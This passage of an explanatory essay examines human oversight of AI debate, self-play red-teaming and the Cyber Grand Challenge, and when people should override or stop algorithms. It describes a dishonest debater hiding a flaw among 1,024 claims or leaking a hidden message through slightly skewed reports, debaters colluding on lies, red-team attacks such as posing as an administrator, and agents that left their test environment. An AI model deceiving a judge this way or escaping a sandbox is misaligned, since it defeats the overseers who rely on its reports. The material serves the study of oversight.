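Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test can show that it has prime factors without finding any. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also find the factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because she could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they constructed less conspicuous arguments of this kind for all the physics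 questions they studied.

To defend a false answer, Alice picks a related claim *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true. She argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies her answer. Exactly one of these two statements is false. If *A* is true, the false statement is the implication; otherwise it is *A* itself. She then defends each statement in the same way with a new claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob therefore has to guess at each of his ten choices, and he finds the flaw in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

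When an argument has a flaw that the opponent can't show, an overseer who holds back will nearly always get the wrong verdict, because the rules treat the argument as correct. But if the opponent could win just by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, it could defeat any long argument, including a true one.

Questions don't help the judge tell the two cases apart. If she asks Bob where the mistake is, he will say that he doesn't know but that there must be one. A dishonest Bob can give the same answer about a true argument that an honest Bob gives about a false one. Alice can't reveal the location because she doesn't know it. In the Gorb debate, a good question might have drawn out a line that the debaters had read, but here neither debater has the missing information.

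The judge also can't rely on how convincing each step looks. If she is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 independent steps, she should be only about 36% sure that all of them are true. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in individual claims for the honest side to win. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

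One study of debate concludes that it can be trusted only when random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. The evidence comes from arguments that people built about physics puzzles, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

One response is to write out the whole argument instead of narrowing it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can succeed with a realistic amount of computation. One debater works through the whole argument, and the opponent can halt it at any step and call for a check of that step alone. The drawback is that the argument must be complete and in terms a human could judge, which for a piece of software would mean documenting how and why every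 part works.

A judge who reaches the correct verdict may still be influenced by the rest of the transcript. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this protocol and show that a debater can skew its reports slightly, within the error that the check allows, and still win. Each report reveals little about the debater's hidden message, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for small errors that persist across several rounds. The result is mathematical. It suggests that a human judge ruling on one claim can still absorb other beliefs along the way, but no one has tested this in debate.

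### Giving the opponent credit for uncertainty

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debate still narrows to one claim at a time, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

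Suppose Alice divides her obfuscated argument into 32 blocks of 32 steps. Neither she nor Bob knows which block contains the false step, so Bob gives each a 1 in 32 chance of being flawed. If Alice picks a block and says that Bob is too pessimistic about it, she is probably right, but she gains little because her reward is proportional to his error, which is only 1/32. Once in 32 times she picks the flawed block and loses enough to cancel those gains. If she does the same with the steps inside a block, Bob's error shrinks to about 1/1,024.

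Bob also estimates at the start how likely Alice's main answer is to be right, and part of her reward depends on agreeing with him. Since he knows that her answer is probably false, she would have done better to give the correct one. A human judges only in the last round, checking Bob's probability for one small claim. The judge no longer has to decide whether to believe Bob when he says he doesn't know where the mistake is, because he now gives an estimate that can be scored under the rules.

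Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's gains from dishonesty small, on average, with somewhat more computation than she uses, even when her argument is obfuscated. But to win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number.

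A conclusion drawn from many studies can meet this condition. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of *q* claims is false has ρ = *q*. With 32 blocks per round and two rounds, training would need on the order of 32² = 1,024 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than choosing steps at random. The protocol therefore can't efficiently reward a long chain in which every step matters, even a correct one. It rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The 32 blocks are only an illustration, since Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so in practice each round could have only a few.

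These guarantees concern rewards during training, averaged over many questions. They don't ensure that the verdict in any particular debate is right, so an overseer can't settle an important question just by letting one debate finish. The overseer also can't safely replace Bob's probabilities with their own halfway through, because the proof relies on estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, and Alice might easily spot the errors in a human's guesses.

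A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. It is still an open question how to turn the protocol into practical training for language models.

### When the human carries out the check wrongly

All these rules still depend on a person who can check one small claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes what happens if that person sometimes makes mistakes. The paper considers a single AI system, so its results apply to debate only by analogy.

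In its main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser draws one of *J* requirements at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the system replies. Let *r* be the probability that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the probability that the organiser performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − *cr*. The organiser rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it only after enough passes to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below a preset limit.

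The reviewer can stop early, as long as she accepts a claim only after reaching the threshold. Stopping too soon may lose a true claim, but it can't make a false one more likely to be accepted, so the limit on false acceptances still holds.

The reviewer's own questions need more care because the AI system may steer them away from the flaw. The paper fixes in advance the probability that each check will be random and lets her follow her suspicions the rest of the time. The guarantee is based only on the random checks. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where a random check exposes a false claim half the time and the reviewer accepts at most a 5% risk of approving one. It assumes the AI system always responds adequately when its claim is true.

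| Checks the human carries out correctly | Chance that each check is random | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 5 | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 11 | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 6 | 53% |
| 90% | 50% | 12 | 28% |

A reviewer who follows her own suspicions half the time has to do roughly twice the work. Carelessness does more damage, because every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Random checks would be impractical for an argument with one false step in 1,024. Even a perfect reviewer would need over 3,000 draws, about three times the number of steps, to reach the 5% limit.

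These results depend on knowing *c* and *r*, which the paper takes as given. Its simulations used language models in both roles, so they don't show how often people make mistakes.

### Asking the human to settle only the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers but share the goal of finding the right one instead of competing. In each turn they look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains why they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or reach a fixed number of turns. If they agree, the judge verifies the shared answer. Otherwise, she has to settle only the crux.

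On difficult expert-level questions where the two models initially disagreed, the collaborative rules raised the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges to 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. Jiang and colleagues did not test human judges or interrupt any of the exchanges, so the gain is evidence for the collaborative rules but little evidence about how much harm intervening would do.

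The judge has less to decide partly because she tends to accept whatever the models agree on. In the mathematical analysis, accuracy therefore depends mainly on how often the models converge on the truth. They can also converge on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Neither model is arguing against the mistake, so the judge has no point of disagreement to examine and will probably approve it. An overseer who knows something both models missed has more reason to step in here than in a debate where an opponent is still looking for the error.

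Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason in good faith. They consider their method and debate similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

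## Automated red-teaming and machine hacking contests

In self-play red-teaming, models learn from the exchange, so an overseer who intervenes in a training run changes what both sides learn from then on. That may be harder to undo than one wrong verdict in a debate. To measure the damage, researchers would have to repeat the same training several times, with people intervening in only some of the runs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The evidence comes instead from comparisons of human and automated attackers, from models trained with and without a learning opponent, and from two hacking contests that barred people from helping their machines.

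### What people decided before GPT-Red began training

Wallace and colleagues left the search for attacks to the models when training GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, but decided in advance what the attacker could change and what counted as success. In a typical exercise, it could alter either one tool response, such as a search result, or a few ordinary files, but never the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It could read the user's latest message and test a limited number of draft attacks on the defender. Its goals included leaking simulated private data and deleting a directory.

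In exercises where the attacker tried to get forbidden advice from a defender, the automatic checks also rejected any attack that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate it, since a real user would learn nothing new from the answer. The models can't decide for themselves what counts as a successful attack, because the attacker gains from a loose definition and the defender from a strict one.

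After training GPT-Red, OpenAI compared it with people on scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, which differed from its training scenarios. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

These figures compare separate attackers, not runs of GPT-Red with and without human interference, so the gap doesn't show that interference harms a run. Part of the gap also seems to come from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, a model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better once it could try drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. They also found GPT-Red easy to steer with examples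 or broad advice about strategy, but they don't report whether steering made its attacks more successful.

### How a change during training could do harm

The attacker's success rate rises and falls during self-play. In a smaller controlled run, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker find a strategy, the defender learn to resist it, and the attacker move on to another. Simple attacks appeared early, followed only later by more complex ones, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning. An overseer who sees the success rate drop may conclude that the attacker has stopped learning and intervene shortly before it finds a better strategy.

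Suppose a run is training an agent like OpenAI's vending machine, and the attacker has started to succeed by posing as an administrator. The overseer adds a filter that blocks every message mentioning an administrator. The attacker's success rate falls at once, but the attacker no longer gets any reward for trying variations on the trick, and the defender gets no more practice at telling real administrators from false ones. An outsider who words the message differently may get past the filter and fool the defender as easily as before.

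An overseer could replace the attacker's drafts with ten attacks she has picked by hand. The defender would learn to resist those ten, but its behaviour would then depend on her choices instead of the attacker's own attacks, so the attacker would learn little about which new strategies to try.

Changing the reward has wider effects. If an overseer doubles the reward for cancelling orders, the attacker will probably spend less effort on changing prices, and the defender may lose some of its resistance to price attacks because it rarely encounters them. The success rates from before and after the change would also measure different things, so she couldn't use them to tell whether the change had helped.

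All three changes are forms of steering, and the harm from each is a prediction based on how the training works. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one side faced a fixed opponent from the start.

### Training against a learning opponent

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker alone, it improved mainly against the defender it had practised on, did worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack. Training it alongside a single defender that was also learning often led to the same repetition. They solved this by using many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for looking for each one's weakness.

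*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed comparison. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, disguising harmful requests and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request, and a separate model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The researchers also trained one model only to attack a fixed defender and another only to defend against a fixed set of attacks.

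Self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse than the attack-only model's. The attack-only model kept beating its fixed defender while its attacks grew more alike. It repeatedly turned to disinformation campaigns, whatever the original request was about. Only about half of its rewrites matched the original request in being harmful or harmless.

The results for defence need more care. The abstract reports a 65.5% improvement in robustness on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, but this compares a self-play model that had extra training on ordinary conversation with a defender that had none. When both had the extra training, the share of successful attacks fell from 43.2% to 24.0%, a reduction of about 44%. The model trained on fixed attacks also did better on some measures:

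| Measure, with extra conversation training for both | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak (lower is better) | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest (lower is better) | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| Refusals of openly harmful requests, XSTest (higher is better) | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful, WildJailbreak (higher is better) | 89.4% | 80.6% |

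The last row suggests that some of the self-play model's resistance comes from refusing more often. The main experiments also used a single small model and exchanges of one message each.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep both sides learning. Suppose each exchange gets a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower, and a plain refusal scores 0. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender must then average at least 0, because otherwise it could do better by refusing everything. If any prompt led to a score below that average, the attacker would do better by using that prompt every time. Therefore no prompt can lead to a score below 0, which the scoring model gives to unsafe answers.

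If the overseer freezes either side, training no longer moves towards this equilibrium. But the proof describes only the end point, which real training may never reach, so it can't show that a short interruption does lasting harm. The two sides might recover once training resumes. Both experiments also kept the opponent fixed throughout, which is a much bigger change than a single patch. They make it plausible that interfering with one side narrows what the other learns, but they don't show how much interference it takes.

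### People and automation on Crucible

Crucible is a website where people practise attacking AI systems, for example by getting a language model to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges. Single attempts succeeded 1.97% of the time. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

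In 160 of the automated cases, the user relied on automation alone, and 76.9% of these succeeded. In the other 187, the user also made manual attempts, and 63.1% succeeded. Because users chose their own methods, this difference does not show that human involvement spoiled the automated work. Someone whose script works immediately has no reason to try anything by hand, so the mixed cases may include more of the difficult challenges and struggling users.

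Persistence explains part of automation's advantage. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0, and a person who made hundreds of attempts would probably succeed more often too. People who write scripts may also be more skilled. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who used automation, partly from the number and timing of requests, and they acknowledge that they probably misclassified some manual sessions. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and has a commercial interest in showing that automated testing works.

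People were faster on some challenges that called for a creative idea. One user got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game, while an automated session on a different challenge needed 614 attempts. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual work was 5.2 times faster, but the ratio between their median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes is nearly eight. Easy challenges also exaggerate the speed advantage, because people solve them before they think of writing a script.

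Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising lines of attack and then let automation explore the variations. People would do their part before the automated search starts, so they would not be intervening in it. The study's data can't show whether this works better than letting a person redirect the search halfway through.

### The winner that stalled in 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, barred human help in its Cyber Grand Challenge because it wanted to know what machines could do alone. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines competed for 96 rounds. Each received programs it had never seen, looked for security flaws, repaired its own copies and tried to prove it could exploit its rivals' copies. In the qualifying round a year earlier, the organisers disqualified any team they caught using human assistance, according to *How We Fared in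 the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), an account by Trail of Bits, a competitor.

David Brumley led ForAllSecure, the company that built the winning machine, Mayhem. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that an air gap separated the machines from outside help. Computerworld reported that the teams sat in a cordoned-off area and watched. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), Brumley recalled that his team had to install Mayhem the night before and that "humans made zero decisions" during the contest.

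Mayhem then malfunctioned. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* describes a crash more than halfway through the contest. According to *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll's (2016) analysis of the score data DARPA released, Mayhem was taking too long to receive data and did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. Brumley's team could only watch. In an article excerpted in BINUS University's *The machine triumphed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, he remembers them chewing their fingernails, "fairly sure" that they had lost. But they had won, as DARPA (2016) confirmed after auditing the results.

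Mayhem could win while idle because of the way the contest awarded points. For each program, a machine earned

availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed or broke the program. Security was 1 if a rival could exploit the program and 2 otherwise. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rewarded successful attacks on rivals. A perfect machine would earn 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing would still earn 200, or 100 if a rival found a flaw.

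From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem earned exactly what fuzyll calculates for a machine that did nothing. Adding up the scores for each round gives the following totals:

| Machine | Up to round 70 | Last 25 rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (first) | 203,442 | 66,600 | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 193,402 | 68,634 | 262,036 |
| Mechaphish (third) | 188,642 | 65,810 | 254,452 |
| A machine that did nothing (calculated) | 191,800 | 66,700 | 258,500 |

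Mayhem lost only about 2,000 points of its 10,000-point lead over Xandra, and none of the other five rivals outscored it in those last rounds. Their repairs often lost them more points for availability than they gained for security. *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a page by the University of Virginia, the university behind Xandra, ranks Mayhem only sixth in both attack and defence but first in availability. Mayhem's design helped its availability even while the system was working, because it could keep a flawed program in use if the repair would slow the program down and an attack seemed unlikely.

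Brumley's team believed Mayhem was losing and would probably have restarted it if the rules had allowed. Judging by the scores, this would have gained little. From round 38 onwards, including the rounds before it stalled, Mayhem never scored more than a machine that did nothing. A restart that took its programs offline could have lost it points. But the fault may already have been holding Mayhem back, and a repaired machine might have done better. With only one case and nothing to compare it to, we can tell that an experienced team misread the situation, but not what an intervention would have done.

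### What the ban on human help bought and cost

The ban on human help made the contest a valid measurement of the machines. Only about 3% separated first place from second, so a few human decisions could have changed the order, and nobody would have known whether the better machine or the better team had won. According to the US Department of War's *DARPA*, an official article from the week of the contest, the machines proved that they could find and fix flaws by themselves in a simplified version of everyday code, which the contest could not have shown if people had helped them.

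The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming run that serves as a test. If a company wants to report how many attacks its model resists, a person who helps the model partway through makes the figure useless, because that person won't be there when customers use the model. When the run is meant to train a better model, there is no such figure to protect, and the case for holding back depends on how the overseer's intervention would affect what the model learns.

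The ban also had drawbacks. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* lists, as one of the agency's aims, a detailed public recording of automated defence systems competing in real time. That recording shows the leading machine doing nothing for about the last quarter of the contest. By Brumley's account, DARPA spent $60 million on the project.

The contest also couldn't measure what people and machines might have achieved together. Mayhem later played against 14 human teams and finished last, although it beat some of them on two of the three days. At one point, a human team suspected a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem could. Brumley concludes that human intuition about where to look combines well with a machine's ability to search.

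The scoring was flawed even though people were kept out. By fuzyll's calculation, a machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. That calculation may overstate the machine's score, because some late attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against unrepaired ones. Still, if DARPA had noticed the problem in round 40 and changed the formula, it would have penalised teams for building their machines around the old one, and the final ranking would have combined scores from two different formulas.

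Corrections are much less disruptive before a contest starts. Brumley's team had planned to hide traps in its repairs that could shut down any rival machine that analysed them with a certain tool. DARPA clarified that the rules forbade this, and the team removed the traps on the last day before the contest.

DARPA provided more opportunities for such corrections in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, working without human help for about 143 hours. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the winning system, notes that they had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems.

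*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers didn't expect to design everything correctly in advance. In the semifinal, a system got credit for repairing a flaw only if it also demonstrated the flaw itself, which was unfair to systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against the demonstrations from all teams. They also held three unscored rounds with separate problems, so that they and the teams could fix faults before the results counted.

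These practice rounds mattered more than they would have in 2016, because a malfunction during the scored run could lose a team far more points. Humans were still banned from helping, and systems now earned points only for what they submitted, so one that stalled from the start would have scored nothing.

### When a person has to step in

A flawed success test is a strong reason to interrupt training. Wallace and colleagues describe a defender told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check treated the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker would earn a reward even though the defender had done nothing unsafe. The attacking models often exploited such ambiguities.

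If training continues, the attacker learns to look for more gaps in the rules, and the defender may learn not to answer in Chinese. A person who knows what the rule was for can recognise the mistake from one transcript, even if they are no better than the models at attack or defence.

She should then stop the run, correct the check and resume from copies of the models saved before the attacker found the gap. If she only corrects the reward and lets training continue, both models keep the habits they learned under the old reward. In a test, she can usually wait, because the model isn't learning from the check's mistakes. When OpenAI reran the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the check recorded one success. People inspected it afterwards and found the check was wrong, so they could correct the result without interrupting the test.

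An overseer should also step in when attacks have collapsed into one type, but the success rate may not reveal this. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept winning as its attacks became more repetitive. The overseer therefore has to read a sample of attacks or track their variety separately. Some repetition is normal while an attacker exploits a new weakness, so she should give the defender time to learn before she intervenes. A pre-set rule could help, such as halting training if a single type of attack makes up 90% of successes for 1,000 steps. Those numbers are illustrative, and the right ones would have to come from trial runs.

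The overseer should give the attacker a reason to search more widely without choosing its attacks for it. Wallace and colleagues did this by adding defenders. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an earlier method intended to make attacks more diverse while keeping them successful. Hand-picked attacks would also add variety, but only of kinds the overseer already knows.

An overseer should immediately stop a run that reaches real systems without permission, as one did in July 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment. The owners of those systems haven't agreed to take part, and some of the damage may be permanent. Stopping may ruin the training run or the measurement, but the overseer can repeat either one.

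GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine also reached a real system, but OpenAI had planned the attack. The model first practised in a simulation, where stopping it would have lost only some unfinished drafts, and then attacked the machine in the office. OpenAI then disclosed the weaknesses it had found.

DARPA could leave Mayhem alone in 2016 because it had limited the possible damage beforehand. The air gap isolated the machines from outside systems, and they had to prove they could take control of a rival's processor without doing harm. When Mayhem stalled, only the team that had built it stood to lose much.

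## When people overrule algorithms

The rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge kept Brumley's team from touching Mayhem, but most people who supervise an algorithm are free to overrule it. Researchers have compared these people's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. In nearly all of these studies, the system makes a complete recommendation and a person accepts or replaces it, so the results apply only by analogy to someone who interrupts a debate or a training run. But they show how well people can tell a system's mistakes from its correct answers, and an overseer needs the same ability partway through a process.

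### People and AI against the better of the two

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone and how well the two performed together. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. The main analysis compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

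On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the combination scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation lower. It still did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the AI helped people but often would have done better without them.

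| Effect sizes | Number | Combination against the better party alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Overriding a verdict is a decision task, so the less favourable figure applies here.

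The last two rows matter most for an overseer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When performance was measured by accuracy, the combination could do worse than the AI alone only if people replaced more right answers than wrong ones. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

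Results varied widely around the average, partly over time. Studies from 2020 and 2021 showed clear losses (g = −0.56 and −0.47), while those from 2022 and 2023 showed none on average (0.01 and 0.11). This could have meant the problem was disappearing.

### Newer evidence and a criticism

The loss from combining humans with AI has not disappeared with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover an almost entirely new set of experiments up to 26 October 2026, all with generative systems. Only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss was smaller without eight outlying experiments (g = −0.20). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only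 small samples of that work, so individual figures may contain errors.

Results were better where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, but the 2024 analysis includes an example of how dividing the work can help. A model sorted images and also estimated how well a person would do on each one. It kept the images where its predicted confidence was higher than the person's and passed on the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the person alone. Neither overrode the other, because each image was assigned in advance to one of them.

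Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result partly reflects how researchers ran the experiments. They re-examined all 74 papers behind it. In a typical study, people came for a single session, made about 30 decisions without practice and never learned which were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where people got that feedback. Humans and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone without feedback (g = −0.17) and better with it (g = 0.12), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with effects of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it.

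No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, the lack of it is a problem for overseers of debate, who usually can't check the answer and may never find out whether an override was right.

The average loss has clear exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with the help of a conventional planning algorithm and a language model. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, in which either a person or the language model worked from the algorithm's advice alone. An overseer therefore needs a way to tell whether her case is one of these exceptions.

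### When an override raises accuracy

For a choice between two answers, a short calculation gives the condition. Let *s* be the share of cases that the human overrides, and *p* the chance that the system is wrong in such a case. With only two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces a right one, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong one. The change in accuracy is therefore

*s* × [*p* − (1 − *p*)] = *s* × (2*p* − 1).

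This is positive only if *p* is greater than one half. The formula depends on how often the system is wrong in the cases where the human steps in, not on its overall error rate.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the overseer 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they divide as follows:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 63 | 7 |
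| Overseer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The overseer and the system disagree in 27 + 7 = 34 cases, and the system is wrong in 7 of those, so *p* is 7/34, or about 0.21. If the overseer overrides every disagreement, accuracy changes by 0.34 × (0.41 − 1) = −0.20, falling from 90% to 70%. This is the overseer's own accuracy, because overriding every disagreement is the same as ignoring the system.

Assuming independent errors favors the overseer, since people and systems often find the same cases difficult. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the share of disagreements when errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the overseer in this example disagrees with the system in only about 26% of cases, but her objections are less likely to be right, with *p* dropping to 0.11. Accuracy still falls to 70% if she acts on all of them.

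Experts may not allow for the overlap between an AI's predictions and their own judgement. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

A weaker overseer can still help if she intervenes only in certain cases. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on every type of case, and she is right 95% of the time on one type that makes up a tenth of cases. If their errors are independent, the system is wrong in about 68% of her disagreements with it on these cases, and overriding it there raises overall accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. Her overrides improve accuracy only if she is right more than 90% of the time on the cases she chooses.

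The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because the human may replace one wrong answer with another. The traveller in the holiday debate, for example, might correctly reject Bali and still pick the wrong destination. If the human's replacement is right only half the time when the system is wrong, *p* has to exceed two thirds.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a rule of overriding only when she feels very sure can fail an overseer, even if she judges her own reliability perfectly. Their theorem concerns two or more *calibrated* predictors, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 95%, it is right 95% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than the least accurate predictor in some situations,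 unless the rule in effect always follows the same predictor.

Her 95% is an average over all the cases in which she feels that sure, including those where the system agrees with her. Suppose she is right in 95 of 100 such cases. The system gets the other five right but makes a mistake in one of the 95. They disagree in six cases and she is right in one of them, so her chance of being right when she overrides the system is about 17%, even though her confidence was well founded overall.

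The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that such situations are common. There are also two ways to avoid the problem. One is to collect data on who tends to be right when the human and the system disagree, the kind of knowledge Berger and colleagues' feedback would provide. The other is to override only when completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility for decisions and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, an overseer can safely reject a debater's quotation from a contract if she has the contract open in front of her and sees that the quotation is wrong. But if she merely finds an argument unconvincing, she is relying on the kind of confidence that the theorem shows can mislead.

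### When a stop is worth its cost

The threshold of one half assumes that a mistaken override does as much harm as a missed one. For a stop, the two costs are often far apart. Let *F* be the cost of stopping a process that was going well, *M* the harm from failing to stop one that was going wrong, and *p* the chance that this one is going wrong. Stopping risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and carrying on risks *pM*. The overseer should stop when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

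*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* and *F* are equal, the threshold is one half, as for an override. If *M* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

Suppose, using the figures from the earlier example, that an agent that pays a company's bills proposes 100 payments, of which 10 are wrong, and the overseer judges each payment correctly 70% of the time. She objects to 34 payments and is right about 7. Cancelling all 34 would leave the company worse off if an unpaid bill did as much harm as a wrong payment. Suppose instead that she only holds them for a day while a colleague phones the recipients, and that a needless delay costs $50 and a wrong payment $1,000. The 27 needless delays then cost $1,350, and the 7 justified ones save $7,000. Her *p* of 0.21 is far below the threshold for correcting the agent but far above the threshold for stopping it, so a weak overseer may be right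 to stop a process even when she should not correct its verdict.

Much of the advantage comes from the telephone calls, because a stop gives somebody time to find out what the overseer didn't know. If nobody uses that time, holding a payment indefinitely amounts to cancelling it, and *F* becomes the full cost of an unpaid bill.

The formula also assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If half of the harm has already happened or will happen anyway, the threshold in the 20-to-1 case rises from about 5% to 9%. And the formula compares stopping now with never stopping, although an overseer can often wait. She can let the opponent reply first in a debate, because a bad argument usually does no damage until someone acts on the verdict, but she can't wait with a bank transfer.

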